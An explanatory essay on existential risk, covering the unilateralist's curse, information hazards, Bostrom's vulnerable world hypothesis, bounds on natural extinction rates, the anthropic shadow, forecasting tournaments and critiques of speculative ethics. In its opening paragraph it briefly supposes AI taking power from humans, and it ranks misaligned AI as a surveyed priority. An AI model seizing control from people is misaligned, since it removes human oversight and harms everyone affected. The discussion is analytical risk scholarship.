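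MacAskill also replied to Hutchinson in the comments on her post. He gave a chance of under 1% that an event by 2100 would prevent life from Earth from ever spreading to the stars, and a chance of more than 50% that one would meaningfully change how good the long-term future is. One of his reasons was that if AI took power from humans, civilisation would continue under the AI's control. He thought humans would probably survive too, though one commenter, Tristan Katz, found the arguments that they would die out quite compelling.

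He also reported a survey from a meeting of specialists in February 2026. Respondents ranked the use of AI to concentrate human power as the top priority, misaligned AI second and biological risks fifth. Only 16 people answered, and he warned that they were probably not typical.

Both sides need an assumption much like the one Thorstad questions. As Hutchinson admits, saving humanity this decade has no lasting effect if it dies out a few decades later. Another commenter, Ben Millwood, added that settling space might make survival permanent, but that it could do the same for people's ideas and institutions. That leaves less contrast between extinction and everything else than Hutchinson first intuited. Some work also serves both aims, and Owen Cotton-Barratt partly rejected the choice between them for that reason in the *Discussion Thread* (2025) of an online debate on the subject.

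### The unilateralist's curse

People who share the same values can still cause a disaster if each of them acts alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider cases in which several altruistic people could each take a step that affects everyone.

Suppose five laboratories have each developed the same engineered microbe, which would do serious harm if released. Each laboratory assesses the danger independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a release is safe, in which case it goes ahead. The chance that all five get it right is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%, so the chance that at least one releases the microbe is 41%. With twenty laboratories, it is 88%. The risk rises even if every laboratory is equally careful, because each additional laboratory is another chance for a mistake, and a single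 mistake is enough to release the microbe.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares the curse to an auction in which bidders guess what an item is worth. The bidder with the highest guess wins, so the winner has probably paid too much.

The calculation assumes that the laboratories make their mistakes independently. If all of them relied on the same flawed safety test, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of a release would stay at 10% however many laboratories there were. Real laboratories are somewhere in between, because they read the same journals and use similar methods but don't share every assumption. The 41% and 88% are therefore upper limits for laboratories that are each wrong 10% of the time and don't influence one another's decisions.

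Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which discourages people from acting alone in such situations. People can follow it in three ways. They can share their evidence and talk until they agree. If they can't talk, each can privately correct for the curse, as a sensible bidder does by bidding less, and act only if the case looks much stronger than usual. Or they can defer to a group decision, such as a vote. If the five laboratories decided by majority vote, at least three would have to be wrong before anyone released the microbe, and the chance of that is under 1% if their mistakes are independent.

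Giving everyone a veto would create the opposite problem, so it is a poor remedy even though it can look cautious. If the microbe were harmless and useful, and each of twenty laboratories had a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, there would be an 88% chance that at least one of them blocked it.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that unilateral action usually does more good than harm. It also notes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody else. A majority can indeed use the argument about the curse to silence a dissenter who is right. But that argument applies to irreversible steps that one person can take on everyone's behalf, and few acts of dissent fit that description.

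Armstrong, who worked at FHI, thinks the argument is correct but that existing institutions often deal with the problem. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should send it on for testing despite some worrying signs, because many later stages exist to catch harmful drugs. Entrepreneurs should try ideas that most people consider worthless, because society gains from the few that work. He thinks the curse matters most where society has no such safeguards, as with new technologies, poorly regulated areas and very rare disasters. That limit seems right. The mathematics is sound, but it gives people a reason to hold back only where nobody else can catch their mistakes.

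### Dangerous knowledge and the order of invention

Publishing research is one of the steps that one person can take and nobody can undo. In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues not to publish evidence that uranium could sustain a chain reaction. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and German scientists soon alerted their own government. The following year, Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi to withhold measurements showing that graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested impure graphite and wrongly concluded that graphite would not work. Historians disagree about how much this mistake delayed them.

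In 2011 Bostrom coined the term "information hazards" for risks that arise when true information spreads and either causes harm or helps someone to cause it. He distinguished several kinds. Data can be dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. So can the idea that a certain weapon is possible, even without any details. A public warning can also do harm, by drawing attention to a method that malicious people had overlooked. The practical advice is to weigh these harms before publishing, and sometimes to publish less or tell fewer people, though Bostrom did not recommend general secrecy.

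In 2011, researchers and journal editors had to decide whether to publish two bird flu studies in full. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. A US government advisory board asked the journals to leave out the details, so that nobody could use them to start a pandemic. Supporters of publication replied that health officials needed to know which mutations to look for in wild viruses. The board changed its mind after seeing revised papers, and the journals published both in 2012.

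The main objection to withholding information is that people who design vaccines or monitor outbreaks may need the same facts as an attacker, and these defenders usually far outnumber attackers. Secrecy also makes bad work harder to criticize. If a laboratory claims that an experiment is safe but publishes neither the method nor the safety assessment, outsiders cannot find mistakes in them. Armstrong complains that the scientists who defended such flu experiments relied on internal reviews and on reviewers who shared their priorities, a problem that more secrecy would have made worse.

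Software engineers have a partial answer. Someone who discovers a security flaw usually tells the manufacturer first, allows weeks or months for a repair, and then publishes. This works because the defenders can use the information before the attackers get it. Biologists often can't do the same, since a vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute than a software update. Whether to publish therefore depends on who can act on the information sooner. Scientists usually have to guess who that is, and those with a discovery to publish have a stake in the answer.

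In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom recommended "differential technological development", which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up useful ones, especially those that protect against other technologies, rather than trying to halt progress. Even if a dangerous technology and the protection against it both arrive eventually, people are safer if the protection arrives first. A government following this advice might fund better masks, cleaner indoor air and faster vaccines before research that makes viruses easier to build.

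Favouring protective technologies is more realistic than Bill Joy's proposal to give up whole areas of research, because funders already choose what to support. But they have to predict which technologies will protect people, and as Collingridge pointed out, a technology's effects are hardest to foresee while it is easiest to change. For example, Thorstad observes that even some people who worry a great deal about extinction oppose research on deflecting asteroids, because anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth may be able to push one towards it. The approach works best for technologies that are hard to turn into weapons, such as those that clean indoor air.

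### The vulnerable world

Bostrom (2019), in *The vulnerable world hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and grey ones, which do both good and harm. They have not yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". Building an atomic bomb requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are expensive and hard to make. This is a fact of physics that nobody knew before doing the research. If anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some metal, glass and a battery, governments could have banned the materials, but some people would still have got hold of them, and cities might soon have been destroyed.

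Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology continues to develop, civilisation will at some point almost certainly be devastated unless it first leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is roughly the present condition, in which states can't reliably prevent crime, the world can't reliably stop states from harming each other, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation if they could. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critique on LessWrong, quotes his threshold for devastation as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global output for over a decade. That would be a global catastrophe but not necessarily an existential one.

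Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability. Easy nukes belong to type 1, in which a technology lets a small group or one person cause mass destruction. In type 2a, powerful states have a strong incentive to do the damage, for example because whoever strikes first with nuclear weapons will win. In type 2b, a great many people each do a little harm and the total is devastating, as would happen if the climate were far more sensitive to carbon dioxide. In type 0, a technology causes devastation by accident, because nobody notices the danger until it is too late. An example is the worry among physicists that the first atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere.

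For type 1, even very good policing may not be enough. Suppose one person in ten million, or about 800 people worldwide, wants to cause a global catastrophe and has the means to try. If the police stop 99.9% of attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is still 55%. Bostrom therefore considers a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, computers examine the recordings as they arrive, and officers step in when they see something suspicious. Type 2 dangers call for strong global governance instead, so that no state can start a war or refuse to cut its emissions.

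Some critics have taken this as a plan. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the critique replies that Bostrom's claim is conditional. Bostrom thinks surveillance on that scale would be necessary if a single misuse of biotechnology could kill billions, and the case for it is only as strong as the probability that the hypothesis is true. The correction is accurate, but the choice is still very hard because nobody can know that probability in advance. By the time someone invents a technology that dangerous, it may be too late to build the system, but a government that builds it without waiting for proof may create a police state to guard against a threat that doesn't exist.

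*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, another post on the same forum, argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. The number matters because if only eight people in the world would try, instead of 800, the same police would have a better than 99% chance of stopping them all. Nobody knows how many would try. Most mass murderers have had more limited aims, but a few groups, such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, hoped to bring about the end of the world.

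The most serious objection is that the remedy could itself be an existential catastrophe. A government that can watch everyone all the time could make itself impossible to overthrow, and Bostrom had classed permanent tyranny as an existential risk since 2002. In 2013 he warned that people could exploit speculative dangers to justify oppressive security agencies and limits on civil liberties. In the 2019 paper he discusses the dangers of surveillance and does not claim that the benefits outweigh them. MacAskill and Assadi use their imaginary world government to illustrate this trade-off. If surveillance removed a 1% risk of extinction but created a 5% risk of permanent tyranny, humanity would be better off without it, assuming that tyranny is about as bad as extinction.

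There may be a gentler remedy. A commenter on the forum post *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)* suggests that drawing one ball can change the colour of those still in the urn. For example, a century of progress in medicine has made it harder for anyone to cause a pandemic. This is differential technological development again, and Bostrom's paper includes similar ideas. This approach is promising against engineered viruses, since clean air and quick vaccines work against many of them. But if anyone could build a bomb in a kitchen, it is hard to think of a defence much gentler than the one Bostrom describes.

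## How are the chances of catastrophe estimated, and can the figures be trusted?

An insurer can estimate the chance that a house will burn down from records of past fires. Human extinction has never happened, so nobody can estimate its probability this way. Records of smaller disasters are of limited help. *Extinction of the human species* points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or have children. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal considers extrapolating from the deaths that AI has caused so far. This would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but the estimate would reflect existing technology rather than the future systems that people fear.

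Researchers have published many estimates of the chance of catastrophe. A few are based on fossils, craters and physics, but the most famous come from asking people what they think.

### What 200,000 years of survival can show

Fossils from Ethiopia show that anatomically modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used this fact to set an upper limit on the chance of extinction from all natural causes combined, including undiscovered ones. They asked how high the yearly risk could have been before surviving that long became very unlikely.

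If the risk of human extinction was the same every year, μ, then the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−μt), where e is about 2.718. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be e^(−20), or about one in 500 million. Humanity could have been that lucky, but it is far more reasonable to conclude that the risk was lower.

To turn this into a bound, we must decide how much luck is too much to believe. If the limit is one chance in a million, μ × 200,000 must equal the natural logarithm of a million, which is 13.8. Dividing by 200,000 gives a risk of 0.000069 a year, or roughly 1 in 14,000. If the limit is one chance in ten, the logarithm is 2.3 and the risk is 1 in 87,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues are almost certain that the natural risk is below 1 in 14,000 a year, and think it is probably below 1 in 87,000.

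Other evidence fits these bounds. If the count starts with the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the 1 in 87,000 bound falls to 1 in 870,000. Typical estimates of the extinction rate for mammal species are no higher than about 1 in 560,000 a year. The frequency of large volcanic eruptions is harder to reconcile with the bounds. One recent study found that eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen about every 17,000 years, and if each one killed everyone, the 1 in 87,000 bound would be wrong. But the worst eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago, does not seem to have come close to killing everyone. Some researchers think it reduced humanity to a small remnant, but archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived before and after it.

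The bound covers only dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk over human history, so it does not apply to nuclear weapons or engineered diseases. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate the nuclear risk with President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis were between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would end humanity, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the 1 in 14,000 bound. Both inputs are guesses, so this is suggestive at most. The bound is more useful as a check on other people's estimates. Even 1 in 14,000 a year comes to only 0.7% a century, so anyone who puts this century's extinction risk at several per cent must attribute most of it to dangers that humans have made.

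### The anthropic shadow

The historical record may be a poor guide to the chances of catastrophe, because people could never find in their own past a disaster that killed all their ancestors, however common such disasters are. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) gave that name to the part of history that nobody could be around to observe, and argued that it leads people to underestimate natural dangers.

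Ćirković and colleagues give the example of a huge volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a given million years, and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving. Out of 200 Earths, 100 would have an eruption, and people would survive on only ten of those. That leaves 110 Earths with people, ten of which have an eruption in their past. The survivors would see a rate of 1 in 11, or 9%, when the real chance was 5.5 times as high. The deadlier the event, the larger the underestimate. If an event always killed everyone, survivors would find no past examples at all, so Ćirković and colleagues concluded that we should have no confidence in history as a guide to such events. They preferred evidence that does not come from the Earth's own past, such as what astronomers know about the stars near the sun.

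The arithmetic is right, but Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that people have drawn the wrong conclusion from it. The arithmetic gives the rate a survivor should expect to find if the true chance is 50%. A geologist has to reason in the opposite direction, from the rate she has found to the true chance. She also knows that her ancestors survived, which would have been unlikely if such eruptions were common.

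Suppose she finds two eruptions in 22 million years, a rate of 1 in 11 per million years. If that is the true rate, the probability of exactly two eruptions is 28%. If the true rate is 1 in 2, the probability is about 1 in 18,000. Her ancestors had a 1 in 100 chance of surviving two eruptions in either case, so that factor cancels out. The lower rate makes her evidence about 5,000 times more likely, so she has no reason to multiply her estimate by 5.5.

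Thomas compares this to a man who tosses a coin to test whether it is fair, while his dog sometimes barks when it lands heads. Once the man has counted the heads, he learns nothing more about the coin from the dog's silence. A Martian who had watched the Earth all along, and whose existence never depended on its volcanoes, should reach the same estimate as the geologist. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post, objects that the effect depends on an arbitrary choice about whom to count as a possible observer and disappears under one of the main theories of how to reason about one's own existence.

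The natural-extinction bound holds on either view. Thomas thinks it needs no correction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how it would change if a species needs a long time to develop science. In their simplest model, the bound rises from 1 in 87,000 to at most about 1 in 53,000. It fails only if science takes a nearly fixed period of about 200,000 years, so that nobody could have developed it early. They find this implausible, partly because some people in Africa made art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe.

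### When the calculation is wrong

Some dangers have little history to consult, so scientists have to calculate the risk from theory. In 2008, as physicists prepared to start the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, some people feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, speaking at FHI's conference on global catastrophic risks, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, or one chance in a number with forty zeros. The chance that a physicist has made a mistake is much higher than that.

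Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out the problem formally. A calculation gives the chance of catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound, but what people need to know is the chance of catastrophe overall. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound, and read P(X|A) as the probability of X if A is true. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

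Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is seriously flawed. If it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound adds about one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

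A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Experiments known to have high stakes have gone wrong too. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb underestimated its power because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

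Long arguments are especially likely to contain errors. Before an earlier American collider started operating, physicists calculated that its chance of turning the Earth into an exotic form of matter was below two in a billion a year. If each of the roughly 30 steps in their reasoning had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3%, far higher than the risk they calculated.

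That collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Bostrom argued that its safety case had a gap. The case relied on the Earth and other bodies having survived bombardment from space, and it ignored observation selection effects. Ord and colleagues use this as a prime example of an undetected flaw, though Thomas has since argued that there was nothing to correct. Whoever is right, some experts made a mistake in a published argument about whether the planet was safe, which supports Ord and colleagues' thesis.

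The weak point is the other 1 in 1,000, the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what this number should be. If it is one in a million instead, the total is only about two in a billion. The formula therefore gives good reason to distrust an extremely small estimate, but it cannot provide a better one. The same reasoning applies to an argument for near-certain doom, except that doubts about the argument should lower the estimate.

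Independent arguments help more than a longer calculation. Mangano and Steven Giddings gave three reasons not to fear black holes from the Geneva collider. First, physicists expect such black holes to evaporate at once. Second, if they did not evaporate, they probably could not shed their electric charge, and the Earth would already have trapped charged ones made by cosmic rays without harm. Third, if they were both stable and neutral, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. All three arguments would have to fail for anyone to be in danger. Ord and colleagues thought this case much stronger than a single argument. They still wanted further analysis before the collider ran, but CERN, the laboratory that built it, went ahead.

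### The famous numbers

Nobody has calculated a total for all the dangers in this way, and the best-known totals are judgements. Martin Rees, for example, used no formula when he gave civilisation even odds of surviving the century. His figure includes collapses from which people might recover, so it is not an estimate of the chance of extinction.

FHI handed out an informal questionnaire at its 2008 conference, and the median answer for human extinction by 2100 was 19%. The respondents gave superintelligent AI and nanotechnology weapons 5% each. They had chosen to attend a conference of several days on catastrophes, so they were not a random sample, and Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution.

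The most quoted estimate is Toby Ord's. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. He assigned 1 in 10 to AI, 1 in 30 to engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 each to nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 10,000 to all natural dangers together. Only the figure for natural dangers is close to a measurement, since he helped derive an upper bound of 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century. The rest reflect his reading of the evidence, and he warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low. AI makes up more than half of the total, so the one-in-six estimate depends largely on his judgment of that risk.

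### The tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to found, tried a more disciplined way of estimating these risks. Tetlock's earlier research had identified "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events a year or two ahead. But Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting contests suit existential risk badly, because forecasters learn very slowly whether they were right and it is hard to find short-term events that stand in for the long-term outcome.

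The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with people from their own group, then joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. Because the organisers could not reward anyone for being right about extinction, they paid for persuasive explanations and for accurate predictions of what other participants would forecast.

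The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert saw a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Estimate | Outcome | Figure | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rees, 2003 | Civilisation fails to survive the century | 50% | One scientist's judgement |
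| Oxford conference, 2008 | Human extinction by 2100 | 19% | Informal survey of participants |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 17% | One philosopher's judgement |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Human extinction by 2100 | 6% | Median after months of debate |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction by 2100 | 1% | Median after months of debate |

The two groups were furthest apart on AI. The median AI expert gave it a 3% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) later used this gap to argue against such estimates. The ranking of the risks is also in doubt. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as an engineered disease to cause extinction, while Ord, who was estimating existential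 catastrophe of any kind, thought engineered pandemics were about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war.

Almost none of the participants changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence impartially, but less so if people look for support for what they already think, especially when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

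Participants also blame the format. In comments on the announcement, several describe slow written exchanges with a dozen anonymous team members, and one recalls forgetting a question before anyone replied to their notes. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who remained may have been unusual. Of the experts, 42% had been to an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, but none of this shows which group was right.

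In a survey of the general public that accompanied the tournament, people gave answers about a million times lower when the researchers asked about extinction in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. One of the institute's employees thought that experts and superforecasters would be much less sensitive to the wording. That is likely, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would change a forecast by a factor of a thousand, and the institute had not yet tested whether the wording affected the tournament's participants.

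### Checking the forecasts

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with the outcomes. Superforecasters and experts had both badly underestimated AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It reached that level in July 2025. Across this and three other AI tests, superforecasters had given the actual results an average chance of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups had been too optimistic about climate technology, expecting machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as was actually captured.

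Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that assumed current trends would continue. People's accuracy also had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. The most and least worried participants had largely agreed about what AI would do in the short run, and disagreed about what would follow. The results therefore don't show that the more worried participants were right about AI, but they do weaken any low estimate of AI risk that depended on slow progress.

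Forecasts of AI's abilities have improved since. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecasts were close on four of five tests and 20 percentage points too low on the fifth, which measures hacking skills. Those forecasts covered a single year and tasks with clear scores, so their accuracy is only weak evidence that estimates of extinction risk are reliable.

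Newer surveys have the same limits. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked thousands of AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over the future. The median answer was 5%. Other respondents were asked only about cases where people cannot control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. A narrower outcome cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so at least one of those medians reflects the wording more than a settled belief. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a panel of experts repeatedly. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the experts gave very rapid AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance on average, though one reader disputes that summary of the answers. The question was also about the speed of progress, not the chance of catastrophe.

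### Which figures rest on data?

In 2020 S. J. Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed ten methods for estimating the chance of catastrophe, including extrapolation from smaller events, computer models, surveys and one person's opinion. They judged each on its rigour, its handling of uncertainty, its usefulness to policymakers and how easily a researcher with little money could use it. They found that no method was best for every purpose, and that people in the field often quoted figures from poor applications of a method when better applications existed.

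Seth Baum replied that the easier a method is to use, the worse its results tend to be, so better estimates will take more work. He also pointed out that the probability depends on how severe an event must be before civilisation fails to recover, and that this threshold is poorly understood. He doubted that decision-makers always need a probability. For example, a government that can cheaply store food against several kinds of disaster may not need to know the odds of each.

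The best estimates are for asteroid impacts. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and physicists can estimate how much dust would darken the sky. For natural dangers as a whole, the fossil record limits how high the risk could be. Estimates for nuclear war can draw on past crises and climate models, but whether a ruined climate would kill everyone is still mostly guesswork. For AI and engineered pandemics, researchers can measure what the technology does now, but they have no record linking those measurements to extinction. The large figures that dominate Ord's total are therefore based on judgement, and only the small ones are based on data.

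### Should governments use them?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore estimates of existential risk from AI. A forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events or a reliable theory, and they argue that neither exists here. They conclude that the estimates rest on intuition and call them "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the tournament, the 75th-percentile estimate among AI experts was at least 100 times the 25th-percentile estimate among superforecasters. The forecasters' written explanations contained much the same speculation that anyone might offer. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a forecaster's intuition can justify restricting people's freedom, because a state that does so owes people reasons they can examine.

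A good track record doesn't solve this problem. Suppose two forecasters both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would exaggerate a one-in-a-million danger ten thousandfold. By one standard scoring method, it would still take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the other forecaster was better, because such rare events hardly affect the score. The same method gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says "zero" and is wrong, which encourages forecasters to guess high.

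This is a strong case against treating the figures as measurements, but their advice about whom to trust is now less convincing. They wrote in 2024 that if any of the estimates deserved weight, the superforecasters' did, but the later check found no real difference in accuracy between the groups.

Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusion is harder to defend than their criticism of the numbers. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. The first reader to comment on their essay asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk, and suggested that policies should be useful whether the risk is high or negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. That is a reasonable principle for a liberal state, but evidence about AI cannot settle it, because it is a view about who should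 bear the uncertainty.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that risk managers often have to work with rough and contested probabilities from experts. When doing nothing is itself a choice, they can't avoid relying on some view of the odds. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, adds that numbers make people accountable, since others can check who predicted AI's progress well. Someone who says only that a disaster "could happen" can never be proved wrong. But checking forecasts this way works much less well for extinction than for next year's test scores.

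Another reader of the essay pointed out that the probability of a catastrophe depends on what people do to prevent it, a problem that better forecasting would not solve. If everyone expects engineers to deflect an approaching asteroid, the estimated risk may be close to zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the mission on that basis. "Doing nothing" is even harder to define for AI, because companies try to make their products controllable for commercial reasons. An estimate is of little use to a government unless the forecaster says which precautions it assumes.

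Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes asking experts how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is and, separately, how strong the evidence against it is, and counting the rest as ignorance. He imagines a six-sided die with three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. There is firm evidence for a star on only one side, but as many as four sides could have one. A gambler who has to give a single probability of rolling a star might say one in three, which doesn't show that half the die is unknown.

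He applies this to a group of worried forecasters who gave AI a 25% chance of causing extinction by 2100. They might have meant that a quarter of the evidence pointed to extinction and three-quarters against it, or that they had almost no evidence and the little they had favoured survival by three to one. The extra questions would not produce new evidence, but without them a minister who heard only "25%" could not tell which position the forecasters held.

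## Should ethicists study technologies that may never exist?

Unlike forecasters who estimate the probability of extinction, ethicists who write about future technologies usually don't say how likely their scenarios are. Critics complain that readers then mistake remote possibilities for coming events. *If and Then* (Nordmann 2007) makes the best-known case against this "speculative ethics". Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at the Technical University of Darmstadt who describes himself as a reluctant ethicist, developed the paper from a talk at an Oxford forum on life extension and human enhancement in March 2006. The James Martin Institute, named after the donor who had funded FHI's first years, organised the forum, and Nordmann's targets included FHI's director, Nick Bostrom.

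### How a possibility becomes a certainty

An "if and then" statement begins with something that might happen and ends with a claim that it needs attention now. Nordmann's clearest example is about ageing. It is reasonable to say that if people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. But people can shorten this to the claim that anyone who doubts the research is an accomplice to murder. That accusation depends on whether the research can succeed, a question the shorter version leaves out.

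Nordmann names nobody who made the shorter claim. His closest example is a remark by Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner for research on ageing, who saw no difference between preventing a death through medicine and preventing it by defeating ageing. A milder example does appear in a 1999 US government brochure, which mentioned a claim that nanotechnology would lengthen lives. It then stated that longer lives "will mean more people on Earth", and raised the question of how many more the planet could sustain.

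He objects specifically to ethicists debating a technology that needs a scientific breakthrough as though the breakthrough had already happened. He is happy for them to discuss glasses, cosmetic surgery and Viagra, which already exist. He also accepts some concern about the future. With global warming, he observes, people first made sure that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it.

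Nordmann also accuses supporters of enhancement of reversing the burden of proof. Bostrom and Toby Ord had argued that anyone who opposes both raising and lowering human intelligence seems to believe that the present level happens to be the best one, and ought to explain why. This is a fair test of consistency, but it requires people to justify their reluctance before anyone has shown that the technology is coming.

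In another essay, Bostrom wrote that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI was "making a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". Nordmann likened this to the reasoning of creationists, who demand equal treatment for their theory because biologists cannot prove evolution absolutely. The comparison looks worse now that governments treat the possibility Bostrom raised as a practical concern. But Nordmann's logical point still holds, because "nobody can rule it out" would be an equally good reason to prepare for time travel. Bostrom needed evidence that such machines were feasible, and the most persuasive evidence came later.

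### Attention, foresight and intelligibility

Nordmann makes three charges against speculative ethics, and an answer to one does not answer the others.

Nordmann's objection that ethical attention is scarce has drawn the most replies. He argues that while ethicists debate machines controlled by thought, they neglect deep-brain stimulation, which already changes patients' moods when it is switched on. They also neglect new materials and the tags and sensors that companies are building into everyday surroundings. In 2009, Nordmann and Rip restated the objection as one about opportunity cost, or what people give up by choosing one activity over another. The editors of a book on nanoethics had argued that raising an irrelevant worry does less harm than being unprepared. Nordmann and Rip replied that this comparison leaves out everything else the ethicists could have studied.

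Nordmann and Rip thought that philosophers make a predicted invention look more credible by discussing it, so its most visionary promoters are the first to call for ethical debate, while hardly anyone has a reason to check their promises. They wanted ethicists to do some of that checking. They also advised ethicists to study particular products, such as antibacterial surfaces, rather than "nanotechnology" as a whole.

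Nordmann also charges that speculative ethicists mislead people by passing off remote possibilities as foresight. This would do harm even if attention were unlimited, because voters and funders might come to believe that a technology is coming whatever they decide. But whether it arrives depends on what governments pay for and what companies choose to build.

Nordmann's last and most philosophical charge is that people cannot intelligibly imagine themselves as something other than they are, so they have no standpoint from which to judge a radically altered human being. He asks whether humanity would be better off if more people were like Gandhi or Martin Luther King, and wonders whether a crowd of them would start beating each other up. He thinks that because nobody can answer such questions, supporters of enhancement treat a person as a machine with separate settings and ask only whether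 each could go higher. This is a good criticism of grand talk about a new humanity, but it is much weaker against modest proposals, since a patient can understand what a better memory would be like without imagining a new kind of human.

### Roache's reply

Rebecca Roache, a philosopher who worked at FHI, answered Nordmann in 2008. She argued that if ethicists had to avoid anything too speculative, scientists would have no ethical guidance as they made progress, and ethicists would have to abandon some of their most important projects. She called the issue of speculation a red herring and said ethicists should concentrate on whatever does most to promote what is valuable. In her view, a sufficiently terrible outcome can deserve preparation even if it is very unlikely.

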